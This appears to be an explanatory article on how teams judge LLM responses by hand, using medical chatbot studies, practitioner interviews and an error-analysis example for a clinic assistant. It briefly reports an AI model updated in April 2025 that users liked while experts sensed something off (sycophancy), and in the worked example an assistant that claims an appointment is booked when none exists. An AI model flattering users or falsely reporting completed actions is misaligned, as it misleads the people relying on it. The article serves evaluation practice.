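# How developers and domain experts inspect LLM outputs by hand, and why thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback falls short

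## What it means to judge a language model's responses for one use

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a vast collection of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Many organisations build products on these models, usually by renting access from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and each has to decide whether the answers are good enough for its own users. They commonly use two kinds of human judgment to decide. One is manual inspection, in which the product's developers or domain experts (people trained in the product's field, such as doctors or lawyers) read a batch of answers and judge them for the intended use. The other is button feedback, the thumbs-up, thumbs-down and similar one-click reactions that users leave beneath an answer.

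A clinic might want an assistant on its website to answer patients' questions. A parent asks, "What should I do if my child is constipated?" and the assistant replies with a few friendly paragraphs. Whether the advice is sound depends partly on the child's age, which the parent did not give. The clinic's doctors have to decide whether to offer the assistant to patients and, if so, which version.

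### Prompts, responses and traces

The prompt is the text that goes into the model, and it usually contains more than the user typed. The clinic's developers might put standing instructions before the parent's question, such as to send anyone with chest pain to emergency care, and their software might add passages from the clinic's leaflets. A response is the text that the model returns for one prompt.

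A trace is the full record of one interaction: the user's messages, the documents the software retrieved, the responses, and any tool calls. Tool calls are requests from the model to other software, such as a search for free appointments. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for teams that build AI products, also includes every step between the user's first query and the final response. Even a complete trace may not show the outcome, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats separately. When a flight-booking assistant says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Likewise, if the clinic's assistant tells a patient that an appointment is confirmed, someone has to check that it is in the diary.

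### Why the same prompt yields different responses

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Anthropic's Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random in proportion to them, which is called sampling. The token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the response is complete.

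A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the likeliest token. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability of token *i*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z* stands for the logits, *K* for the vocabulary size and *T* for the temperature. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The top token has a probability of about 67% at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2, so at 2 the model picks one of the other two tokens almost half the time.

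The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token instead. In practice, the same prompt can still produce different responses at this setting. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number can leave zero instead of 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number it groups depends on how busy it is and affects the order of addition. The resulting tiny difference in a score can change which of two closely scored tokens is chosen, and the responses differ from that point on.

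*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested two small models from 2024 by repeating prompts exactly. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Some newer models don't let developers lower the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users cannot set it for OpenAI's GPT-5, and the tutorial site Real Python reports that Anthropic's service rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

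A model's responses to the same prompt can differ in wording but not in quality. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* reports that GPT-5's success rate stayed close to 96% across three runs on the same set of software-testing tasks. Quality varies more on prompts that the model gets right only some of the time. If a response to one question is acceptable three times in four, and three patients ask that question, the chance that all three get an acceptable response is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. Anthropic uses the same arithmetic for products whose users expect consistency. A doctor who reads one response to each of a few hundred questions can get a fair estimate of the overall failure rate, but learns little about how often the model fails on any single question.

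### Fine-tuning and candidates

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional data, which leads it to imitate the patterns in that data. A clinic might fine-tune a model on several hundred replies its nurses have written to patients, hoping the model will write with the same tone and caution. The result depends on which replies the developers include, how long they train the model and which model they start from. Each combination produces a slightly different model, and nobody can tell from these choices alone which one will write the best answers.

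A team that does not fine-tune a model still has many options to choose from. Anthropic, for example, does not currently offer fine-tuning through Claude's API. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nineteen practitioners, who mostly worked with ready-made models and adjusted the prompt or the surrounding software. The models, fine-tuned versions or prompts that a team must choose between are its candidates. If the clinic combined two base models, two training sets and three versions of the standing instructions, it would have twelve candidates.

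Large developers face the same choice with their own models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one updated model and evaluates it for launch.

### What a benchmark score covers

The easiest way to compare candidate models is to look up their benchmark scores. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standard test made up of a fixed collection of tasks, a procedure for running them and a metric for scoring the results. Because every model is tested on the same tasks, the scores are comparable across models, and developers publish them with each release. Using them to draw up a shortlist is reasonable.

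van der Maden and colleagues call this model-level evaluation. They set it against product-level evaluation, which covers the whole system in its context of use, including the interface and the work around it. The difference is plain in the clinic's case. A patient may need the right telephone number for the night nurse, or advice that agrees with the leaflet the doctor handed over that morning. No public benchmark contains the clinic's telephone numbers or leaflets.

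Another weakness of medical benchmarks is that their questions are unlike patients' questions. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, print the two kinds side by side. The question from the US medical licensing exam describes a 46-year-old woman in a long paragraph, with her pulse, blood pressure, weight loss and eye examination findings, and has one correct option. The patients' questions are a single line, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?", and a doctor would respond to most of them by asking for more details.

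Researchers have two terms for such mismatches. A test lacks construct validity if it does not measure the ability it claims to measure, and it lacks ecological validity if it ignores how people use the model in practice. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar examined 53,587 tasks from eight benchmarks related to personal health data and found both problems. The tasks focused heavily on data analysis and largely left out other parts of health tracking, such as deciding what to record.

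The best direct evidence that a model can score well on exams without being useful comes from an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave each participant a medical scenario and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used one of three models, and the rest used whatever they would use at home. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario directly. Participants who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than those without them. Participants often left out symptoms and sometimes didn't act on a correct suggestion. Two people who described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words received opposite advice, one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

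Bean and colleagues also scored the models on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may serve patients better, but an exam score would not show that they do. In interviews for *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024), developers outside medicine who had made the same comparison for their own products said they had found no correlation.

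### Safe, complete and suitably worded

In a situation similar to the clinic's, Draelos and colleagues put 222 questions from patients to four public chatbots in late 2024, and fifteen physicians judged the 888 responses. Depending on the chatbot, the physicians marked 21.6% to 43.2% of responses as problematic and 5% to 13% as unsafe.

In response to the parent's question about constipation, GPT-4o referred to a baby and suggested water or a little diluted fruit juice. This is unsafe for infants under six months, because water can fatally disturb the balance of salts in their blood. Another chatbot answered a question about what to do after a miscarriage with advice on physical care, grief and future pregnancies. Even if all of this was true, the response was incomplete because it did not say when to go to an emergency department or that a follow-up scan matters. The physicians' instructions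 counted a response as badly written if a patient would not understand its technical language, or if the critical point came at the very end of a long text. Poor writing was the least common fault, so most of the dangerous responses were well written.

These qualities vary independently, and a single average hides that. Each also needs a threshold. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) uses 540 responses from five older models to questions about prenatal care and young people's mental health. A response counted as complete if a clinician found no omissions or only mild ones, meaning omissions that call for no action. By that standard 34% were incomplete, and the share would have been higher for a clinic that accepted no omissions at all.

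Models have improved since 2024, but they can still give unsafe advice. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, published in September 2026, raters classed 28 of 300 responses about diabetic nerve pain as unsafe or potentially unsafe, six of them to a major degree. The questions and raters differ from those of Draelos and colleagues, so the two sets of figures cannot show a trend.

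### Automatic graders and live experiments

Reading responses takes time, so teams also use LLM judges, which are language models instructed to grade another model's responses. The clinic could give a judge a written description of an incomplete answer and have it check ten thousand responses overnight. Its grades are useful only to the extent that they match the doctors' grades. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a 2026 evaluation of chatbots for rheumatology patients, relied on model-generated ratings of 6,291 responses. The share with the top rating was 95.3% for safety, 63.7% for completeness and 21.9% for readiness to go to a patient. On a separate rating, 45.0% were rated as fully following the medical guidelines. Those guideline ratings agreed only weakly with physicians' ratings (0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement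 and 0 is the level expected by chance), so the 45.0% is a rough estimate at best.

A reward model also scores responses, but developers train it to predict the ratings or rankings that people have given to responses. They can then use its scores to choose among responses or to train a language model. OpenAI describes a training loop in which the language model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The language model can therefore learn whatever the raters tended to reward, including a pleasant manner.

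An A/B test compares versions on real users. The clinic would show one version to a randomly chosen group of visitors and another to a second group, then compare what the groups did, such as how many still telephoned the clinic. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would explain is due to the versions. Its meaning for patients depends on what the clinic counted.

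### Readers and users

A reader and a user can judge different things about the same response. The physicians in the study by Draelos and colleagues saw a patient's question with a chatbot's response and did not know which chatbot had written it. Each physician assessed all four chatbots' responses to a question, in random order, and was asked whether each response was as good as a written answer from a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty. The physician marked it acceptable or problematic, scored it from 1 to 5, tagged the faults in any problematic response and could add a comment. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), five clinical raters scored 252 responses about diabetic kidney disease on each of the qualities in the title. Few development teams work this formally, but their readers also set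 time aside, have other responses to compare and must give a verdict on every one.

The parent on the clinic's website is reading a single response while looking after a crying child. The parent knows things that the doctor reading a batch of responses does not, such as the child's age, and will find out whether the advice helped. But the parent can't see most of what a doctor would check, and as Draelos and colleagues point out, patients may not realise that a response is dangerous until they have acted on it. The page shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons but doesn't define a good answer. The parent might press thumbs-up out of relief or in thanks for a kind tone, or may press neither.

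OpenAI consults both its own experts and users before it releases a model. The experts spend time with each candidate in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI then runs small A/B tests to collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Before an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, some of the experts thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it.

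## What developers and experts say they do

Many people besides OpenAI's experts judge a model by reading its responses and noticing what feels wrong. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed developers at start-ups, universities and large companies about how they evaluate language models, and most said they read some outputs by hand. The studies are mostly small and rely on people's accounts of their own work. Researchers recruited many participants through their own contacts, and people who agree to talk about evaluation may care about it more than the average developer.

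### From ten responses to a thousand

Gero and colleagues interviewed eight people from their professional networks before designing software for reading many responses at once. Three were founders or chief technology officers of start-ups that make writing tools, two were doctors, one was a researcher studying the creative abilities of language models, and two were artist-researchers who build chatbots to examine attitudes towards queer identities. All eight inspected responses by hand and said that automatic evaluations had not been useful for developing applications.

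Developers had improvised their own methods for inspecting responses. Many pasted them into a spreadsheet, which made them easier to read and share. One founder gathered a few people in a conference room to read every response in a large set. He especially wanted to find the rare bad responses, because he thought preventing them was key to keeping users' trust. A failure that occurs once in several hundred responses barely changes an average score, but someone who reads them all will probably notice it.

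Another founder printed a thousand responses, read them all, noted which ones "worked" for the intended use, and used those notes to choose a fine-tuned model. The marks were about as simple as a thumbs-up, but the founder knew what the product was for and judged every response. Both doctors were evaluating models for clinical research. One described slow, highly skilled annotation that graded the model's responses with the same metrics used to grade doctors.

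Gero and colleagues use "mesoscale" for the range from tens to hundreds of responses, which is more than the one or two that a chat window shows at a time but fewer than the many thousands in a typical annotation study. Their interviewees made many of their decisions about models and prompts at this scale. That is enough responses to show how much a model's output varies, but few enough for one person to read. Because the responses resemble one another, important differences can be easy to miss. Comparing them is slow in a chat window and awkward in a spreadsheet.

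In *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) interviewed ten Google colleagues who worked with text datasets for language models, including training data and model responses. All ten checked their data by scanning it in a spreadsheet. One read the first ten examples "and then maybe some in the middle". If the file is sorted by topic or date, the first ten rows may not represent the rest.

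The interviewees knew this habit had weaknesses. They admitted they tended to look for confirmation that the data made sense, and some model developers looked at their training data only when the finished model surprised them. All ten called data quality a major challenge, but they had no shared definition of it. They described their reliance on spreadsheets as a personal habit, not best practice, and assumed others used something more sophisticated.

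*The Evolution of LLM Adoption in Industry Data Curation Practices* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) draws on the same ten interviews and adds a later study in which twelve practitioners tried two prototype tools built on language models. It reports a shift towards reading a model-written summary first and opening individual examples only when something needs a closer look. Because the participants were trying the researchers' own prototypes, the study is better evidence of what they would be willing to do than of what they did every day.

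### How common the practice is

The earliest survey predates ChatGPT. In *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people who worked on text-generating systems and surveyed 61, most of them researchers, using snowball sampling, in which participants pass the invitation on to people they know. In the survey, 77% said they always or often examined generated texts by hand. Of those, only 38% (roughly three in ten of everyone surveyed) always or often followed a formal method, such as a set of labels or a rule for choosing which texts to read. One interviewee read a lot of samples and chose the system that "overall seems to be better".

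The respondents trusted their own reading more than the standard automatic metrics of the time, many of which counted the words that a generated text shared with a reference text. Seventy-one percent considered manual inspection by practitioners reliable, compared with 50% for automatic metrics and 56% for ratings by crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online). They put the most trust in how people used a system after its release, which 89% considered a reliable measure, although only 30% evaluated released systems with users.

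In *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 Microsoft employees and emailed a survey to 12,878 more. They received 332 replies, of which 182 concerned products built on language models. Manual effort was a problem for 76.6% of respondents. Van der Maden and colleagues later mistakenly cited this figure as the share of teams' effort that went into manual testing. One interviewee said that nobody could fully automate the process because "it requires us to keep our brain on". The response rate was below 3%, partly because the researchers had emailed anyone who had contributed to a code repository that used a language model. Developers with evaluation problems may have been more inclined to answer.

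In the Microsoft interviews, developers said privacy rules prevented them from seeing what commercial customers typed or what the model replied, so they could not read the responses that mattered most. In the survey, 42.1% said their test cases depended heavily on synthetic data, which language models had often written. Developers who rely on such data can read every test response carefully and still miss the requests that real customers make.

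*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence, collected between April and November 2025, about agents, which are systems where a language model carries out a task in several steps using other software. Of the respondents whose agents were in use or on trial, 74% relied on people to check the results. Only 31 people answered that question, and the category includes users and operators who approve an agent's work in live use, such as an engineer who reviews a proposed repair before carrying it out. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 15 of which had no set of test tasks with expected answers and depended on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring.

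Human checking was common in all three groups, including the two that researchers surveyed after ChatGPT and LLM judges had arrived. In the first group, 77% often read generated text; in the second, 76.6% reported manual effort; and in the third, 74% had a person somewhere in the checking process. Because these are different measures, they don't show that the rate of human checking held steady over several years.

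### Vibe checks and more formal methods

The fullest account of what teams do comes from van der Maden and colleagues, who carried out their nineteen interviews between February and May 2025. The participants worked in fields such as healthcare, law, education and car manufacturing, at organisations ranging from fewer than five people to more than 500. The researchers found them through professional networks, social media and industry conferences, and they sorted the participants' accounts into ten practices:

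| Practice | What it involves | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe checks | Informal first tests of what the system can do | 12 |
| User feedback | Ratings, interviews and watching people use the product | 17 |
| Expert evaluation | Repeated work with specialists, such as lawyers who check legal accuracy | 15 |
| Automated tests | Leaderboards, word-overlap scores and LLM judges | 13 |
| Extracting criteria | Turning a vague aim, such as "appropriate", into something a reader can check | 14 |
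| Choosing metrics | Picking measures that the team can explain and act on | 14 |
| Building reusable methods | Turning improvised tests into shared tools and routines | 11 |
| Agreeing on aims | Meetings to settle what the team is evaluating | 13 |
| Documenting | Keeping prompts, reference answers and definitions for later projects | 6 |
| Arguing for evaluation | Persuading colleagues to give it time and money | 10 |

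The numbers are counts of participants who described a practice, so they do not measure how much time it took or how well it worked. For instance, thirteen participants had tried automated tests, but none had found a test as reliable as they wanted.

Participants usually began with a vibe check, which they described as a gut feeling. Only three could clearly explain what they did. One of the three deliberately showed colleagues a flawed prototype so they would see the errors and start planning for them. Another, who worked on an educational product, wrote down what he liked and disliked about each response and turned the notes into explicit criteria.

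A designer of a creative writing assistant worked more systematically. She ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters, collected the results in a huge spreadsheet and read lines aloud to hear whether they sounded like a real person and like that particular character. She gave each a mark, probably out of ten, she recalled, and compared the prompts. She called the whole procedure "vibes", and the marks depended on her ear for dialogue.

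A data scientist who built summarising tools for law enforcement used the informal stage as preparation. He tried prompts by hand to learn what to look for, then generated a larger set of responses using different models, instructions and temperature settings. He put these in a spreadsheet for the product's users to rate.

People outside product teams also test models by hand. For *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all with technical backgrounds, and 82% had tested a model informally with their own prompts. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing responses side by side. When judging a response, 92% considered whether it was correct, 59% whether it was clear, and 41% whether it suited the way they worked. This kind of informal testing, or vibe check, is therefore often a check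 for errors, and how well it finds them depends on what the reader knows.

### Working with domain experts

Fifteen of the nineteen participants interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues brought in domain experts. They usually consulted the same experts over a long period, using their reactions to gauge whether the product was improving as it changed. One company working on retail applications first interviewed interior designers, then showed them the product for comment, and later had them score the accuracy of its suggestions on a rating platform built for the purpose. Expert help is expensive, and staff who test products internally find the work boring.

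*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an arrangement worked from week to week, which interviews cannot show. One of the researchers joined a development team for twelve weeks, from June to August 2025, and logged 70.8 hours of observation. The team's three developers worked at a private US university and were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Their main experts were consultants from the university's teaching centre, who gave lecturers the same kind of advice in person.

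The developers first hoped to record real consultations, but learned that recording could discourage lecturers and damage the trust the service relied on. They staged some conversations with four participants instead, but these produced too little material and needed heavy editing. Next they built a simulated lecturer that asked questions, and 18 paid experts typed replies to it. This yielded more than 130 conversations, still too few for fine-tuning. The team expanded them into 1,000 synthetic conversations and, short of time, trained the model without evaluating the new conversations directly, so no expert had read most of the training data.

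The plan for judging the chatbot changed in a similar way. The developers drafted criteria from general guidance on good teaching advice, found them too generic, and revised them in three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. An LLM judge would later apply the criteria, which confused some experts, who kept assessing the chatbot's advice instead of the criteria. The experts did notice where the judge's scores differed from their own opinions and reworded criteria in response, but they couldn't immediately see whether a new wording changed the scores.

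The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's responses, so that it could compare their ratings with the judge's. This soon proved too tedious, because for each conversation an expert had to read the whole exchange, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. The developers took over the rating, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would judge. They also adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the manual ones, which now included their own.

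When most responses scored perfectly on a criterion, the technical lead thought it might be unimportant and tried another that might distinguish the models. This makes sense for choosing between two models, but it is a riskier way to decide which criteria matter, because a safety requirement remains necessary even if both models currently meet it.

One expert enjoyed taking part but was uneasy about handing over "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might do the expert's job. Several said they were willing to help because the project belonged to their own university, and would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company, so companies may find it harder to get the same commitment. The study covers a single team and ended before the chatbot was in regular use, so it cannot show whether the developers' ratings were good enough.

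### When a result does not lead to a change

Seventeen of the nineteen participants interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues had trouble turning their findings into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap. In one case, a very small team tested a training chatbot with a range of people, and a young Black woman said it seemed patronising. The developers had not noticed this but agreed it was a problem. They could not tell from her comment whether to change the tone set in the prompt, the chatbot's character, the length of its responses or the order of the conversation.

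At a large software company, one participant held a meeting to settle what her colleagues meant by evaluation, and found that designers, product managers and engineers meant different things. They settled on "groundedness", which is whether the documents customers supplied support the answer. The product managers understood it best, and her colleagues objected to it less than to the alternatives. She then asked what the team would do if the groundedness score was 0.5. The best reply she got was that they would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

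Two things were missing there, a diagnosis and a decision about what score would be unacceptable. If a score of 0.5 meant that the documents supported only half of the statements in the answers, the search software might have fetched the wrong documents, or the model might have failed to use the right ones. These problems have different remedies. Someone who opened a few of the traces could often tell which had happened, so a low score is a reason to start reading them. But a company has to decide for itself what score is unacceptable, even if it reads the traces and improves the metric. Another participant had seen colleagues respond to late findings by launching anyway and promising to deal with the problems afterwards.

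van der Maden and colleagues suggest remedies based on the teams that coped best. A team can write down in advance how each part of the system is likely to fail, how it would detect the failure and what it could adjust. It can ask experts to explain why a response is bad as well as marking it wrong, and it can change one thing at a time and record the effect. These are reasonable suggestions, but they rest on participants' accounts, and nobody in the study compared teams that followed them with teams that did not.

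### A stopgap or a lasting need

People may inspect responses by hand because automatic methods are not yet good enough, and some practitioners see it that way. The tool developers whom Qian, Reif and Kahng interviewed said common tools were lacking because the field is new. Among survey respondents at Microsoft, 50.6% had already adopted LLM judges, and almost all of those had found them at least somewhat useful. The university team chose to use an LLM judge because relying on experts alone would have taken too much time and money. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 83% of respondents were interested in tools that would make their informal testing more structured or automatic.

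van der Maden and colleagues take the other view. They argue that manual inspection may be a necessary adaptation to language models, which teams should make more systematic instead of trying to replace. They set this against earlier work, and say that Zhou and colleagues described an "in-between phase" in which practitioners were waiting for better metrics. In the original, the phrase comes from a single interviewee, who was talking about people using every automatic metric they could find. Zhou and colleagues did criticise informal reading, but mainly because researchers seldom explain how they do it, and they recommended making the method explicit. On that point the two studies are closer than the later one suggests.

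The argument that developers need to inspect outputs by hand rests on four features of the work. General-purpose models have to serve specific uses that their makers did not design them for, responses vary and often have no single correct version, familiar metrics do not show what to fix, and new evaluation tools take too long to learn. The time needed to learn new tools is a temporary obstacle, so it is equally consistent with the view that manual inspection is a stopgap. Better diagnostic software could also make it easier to see what to fix. The lack of a single correct answer is harder to remove because it comes from differences between people.

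A participant who worked on voice systems for cars said that when the model did something only roughly related to a request, the technical staff saw a bug, while the person who had made the request was delighted and thought it had done what they wanted. An experiment by Itzhak and colleagues also shows how much a ranking of models can depend on the user the judge is evaluating for. They had models rewrite standard programming problems to suit an imagined user, then asked LLM judges to compare two models' responses from that user's point of view. For a beginner, GPT-5.1 won 9% of its comparisons with GPT-4o on the original problems and 94% on the personalised ones. When the problems were reworded without reference to the user, it won 8%. The users were imaginary and one of the judges was GPT-5.1 itself, so this is weak evidence about real beginners.

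Teams need to read less when a task has a checkable answer. Pan and colleagues found that developers of coding agents could get results quickly by running the code and its tests. A team whose agent dealt with insurance approvals had no such test and learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Most teams in the study were closer to the insurance team's situation. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also kept people involved. At two of them, experts received the responses on which the judge had low confidence, along with a random sample of the rest.

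That arrangement suggests a way to divide the work that fits both readings. Once people have agreed on a written standard, a judge can apply it to far more responses than they could read, and judges have probably improved since these teams described their work in 2025. Deciding the standard for a new product is a different task. The university developers had a judge from the start and could write criteria for it without help, but one of them estimated that those criteria would get them to about six out of ten and that the experts' contribution could raise that to nine.

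## How a batch of responses is read and its failures sorted

Teams that need their own criteria often build them from notes on individual responses. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach developers how to evaluate AI products, call this procedure error analysis and give instructions for it in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (2025, revised September 2026). A domain expert draws a sample of traces, writes free-form notes on what is wrong with each one, sorts the notes into failure categories, and counts the notes in each. The expert then reads more traces until they add nothing new.

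This procedure is practitioners' advice, published on hamel.dev with a warning that the answers there are "sharp opinions" and not universal truths. Husain and Shankar do not report an experiment comparing products built with and without the procedure, although researchers have tested a few of the assumptions behind it.

### A method from the social sciences

The procedure comes from grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. Researchers assign labels, called codes, to what they find in interviews or field notes, then build categories from those labels instead of starting with a hypothesis.

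Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, describe three stages of coding. In open coding, the researcher attaches descriptive labels to each document. In axial coding, the researcher links labels across documents and groups them into broader categories. In theoretical coding, the researcher joins the categories into one account of the subject. Throughout, the researcher checks new material against the existing categories and revises them where it does not fit, which *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) calls constant comparison.

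Husain and Shankar keep open and axial coding but end by counting the failures in each category, which helps a team decide what to fix first. The method suits a new product because nobody knows in advance how the product will fail.

### Choosing what to read

A reader can only find faults that are in the sample. *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) compares several ways to choose one. A random sample is equally likely to include any trace, so it tends to resemble the whole, but a small one can miss rare cases. Software can also group traces by content so that the reader can take a few from each group. This keeps the most common question from filling the batch, though the sample depends on how the software forms the groups.

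The reader can also choose traces that seem likely to contain failures, such as very long conversations, traces that an automatic check has flagged, or those with responses that users marked down. These signals are imperfect. A conversation may be long because the patient was talkative, and an automatic check mostly finds the kinds of problem it was built to detect. Husain and Shankar advise teams to explore broadly at first and rely more on these signals later, but to keep some random traces in every batch.

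A product that has not launched has no traces from users, so the team must invent questions. *Error analysis to find failure modes* (Strick van Linschoten, 2025) records how Husain and Shankar taught this in their course. The team picks at least three dimensions on which uses of the product differ, writes about 50 combinations, discards those that make no sense, and turns the rest into 100 realistic questions. The clinic might vary the medical topic, the person asking and the style of writing. One combination would be a grandparent who asks about a child's rash in a hurried, misspelled message. If the team chooses the dimensions too narrowly, the sample will miss whole kinds of use.

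### Writing the notes

Husain and Shankar want a domain expert to read the responses and write down anything that seems wrong from the user's point of view. A useful note is specific enough to show a developer what happened, which a category alone would not. *Evals* (2024) records an advice session with the developer of a text-message service for people who look after relatives. Its sample spreadsheet has a row in the category "Memory", with a note that the assistant suggested respite care again without acknowledging that it had come up the week before.

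Readers should also record faults that the model did not cause. In an example from hamel.dev, a shopping assistant tells a customer that an order has shipped but provides no tracking link. The assistant may have no way to fetch one, but the customer still needs it. For the same reason, the guidance there is to leave the cause of a fault until the team has decided which problems matter most. A medical expert should still explain why a response is bad for the patient, but finding out which part of the software produced it is separate work that would slow the reading down.

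When a trace contains several faults, a beginner should note only the first, because an early error often causes later ones. Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever and the clinic's software retrieves the leaflet for adults. The response gives an adult dose, and the next response tells the parent how often to repeat it. Noting all three errors would make them look like separate problems, although correcting the search might remove them all. Husain and Shankar add that readers can record every independent fault if they have time.

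According to Strick van Linschoten's notes, reviewing 100 traces takes about an hour, or 36 seconds each. That might be enough for short exchanges, but a doctor who has to check a dose against a leaflet will need longer.

The 2025 course taught people to read all 100 traces themselves. Under the revised guidance, the expert first annotates at least 30 unaided. An AI agent then searches the rest of a pool of about 100 for similar cases, which the expert accepts or rejects. Husain and Shankar (2026) explain in *How many examples do I need for an eval?* that an agent's early guesses could bias the expert, who might then miss faults that take product knowledge to recognize.

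An experiment with a different kind of text supports that concern. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) paid 410 crowdworkers to label quotations from community discussions with themes from a fixed list. Some saw labels suggested by a language model, and others worked without help. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them, which changed the overall mix of labels. They generally felt more confident but worked no faster. In the main set, they averaged 66 to 91 seconds per quotation, against 54 without suggestions, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The models also scored higher when the researchers used the assisted labels as the answer key.

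The participants were not experts, and they chose from a list instead of writing their own notes. The experiment therefore supports reading some traces unaided, but it does not show that 30 is the right number.

### From ten notes to four categories

Suppose the clinic runs a trial of its assistant and a doctor reads 40 randomly chosen traces. She finds nothing wrong with 30 and writes a note on each of the other ten. She fills in the last column only after reading all 40.

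| Trace | Subject | Doctor's note | Category, added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Constipated child | Suggests juice without asking the child's age | Missing detail |
| 7 | Ibuprofen for back pain | Doesn't ask what other medicines the patient takes | Missing detail |
| 9 | Sudden severe headache | Advises rest, with nothing about emergency care | No warning signs |
| 12 | Flu vaccination | Says the appointment is booked, but the diary is empty | False confirmation |
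| 15 | Hay fever tablets | Never asks whether the patient is pregnant | Missing detail |
| 18 | Dressing after mole removal | Says a week, but our leaflet says two days | Conflict with clinic information |
| 23 | Child's fever | Gives a dose without asking the child's weight | Missing detail |
| 26 | Two days of vomiting | Doesn't describe the signs of dehydration | No warning signs |
| 31 | Contacting the night nurse | Gives last year's telephone number | Conflict with clinic information |
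| 38 | Chest infection | Doesn't say when to come back if antibiotics fail | No warning signs |

The first count is four missing details, three responses with no warning signs, two conflicts with clinic information and one false confirmation. The doctor could have put the first seven under "incomplete", but developers would fix the missing details by having the assistant ask a question, and the missing warning signs by having it add advice. Lu and colleagues found the same problem in a published set of categories for shopping agents, where the label "inefficient plan" covered agents that switched between pages without using what they found, as well as other kinds of inefficiency that needed different fixes.

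She then gives each category a definition that a reader can answer with yes or no. Strick van Linschoten's notes recommend this because grades from one to five are too easy to leave vague. For "no warning signs", she writes, "The response does not name the symptoms that should send this patient to urgent care." She then rereads and recodes all 40 traces. Two responses that she passed on the first reading, when she was thinking mainly about whether the advice was correct, now fail. This raises the count for "no warning signs" from three to five, making it the most common category, and 12 of the 40 traces now have a fault.

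Developers need not fix the most frequent failures first. The false confirmation occurred only once, but a patient who relies on it will miss an appointment, and the developers may be able to prevent it with a simple check of the diary.

Another doctor might sort the same notes differently. One way to test categories is to ask people who have not seen them to describe the faults in their own words. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) did this with 200 failed debates between models. Three annotators described what had gone wrong in each debate, and the researchers checked how many descriptions fitted their categories. After that, the annotators saw the categories for the first time and applied them.

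Lu and colleagues compared experts' failure categories with those from software that automates the whole procedure. On three sets of agent traces, the software recovered between 73% and 91% of the experts' categories and proposed some that the experts did not have. The percentages are approximate because another language model decided which categories matched. The results suggest that a different reader can find much of what experts find, but that the exact list depends on who sorts the notes.

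### How reading changes the standard

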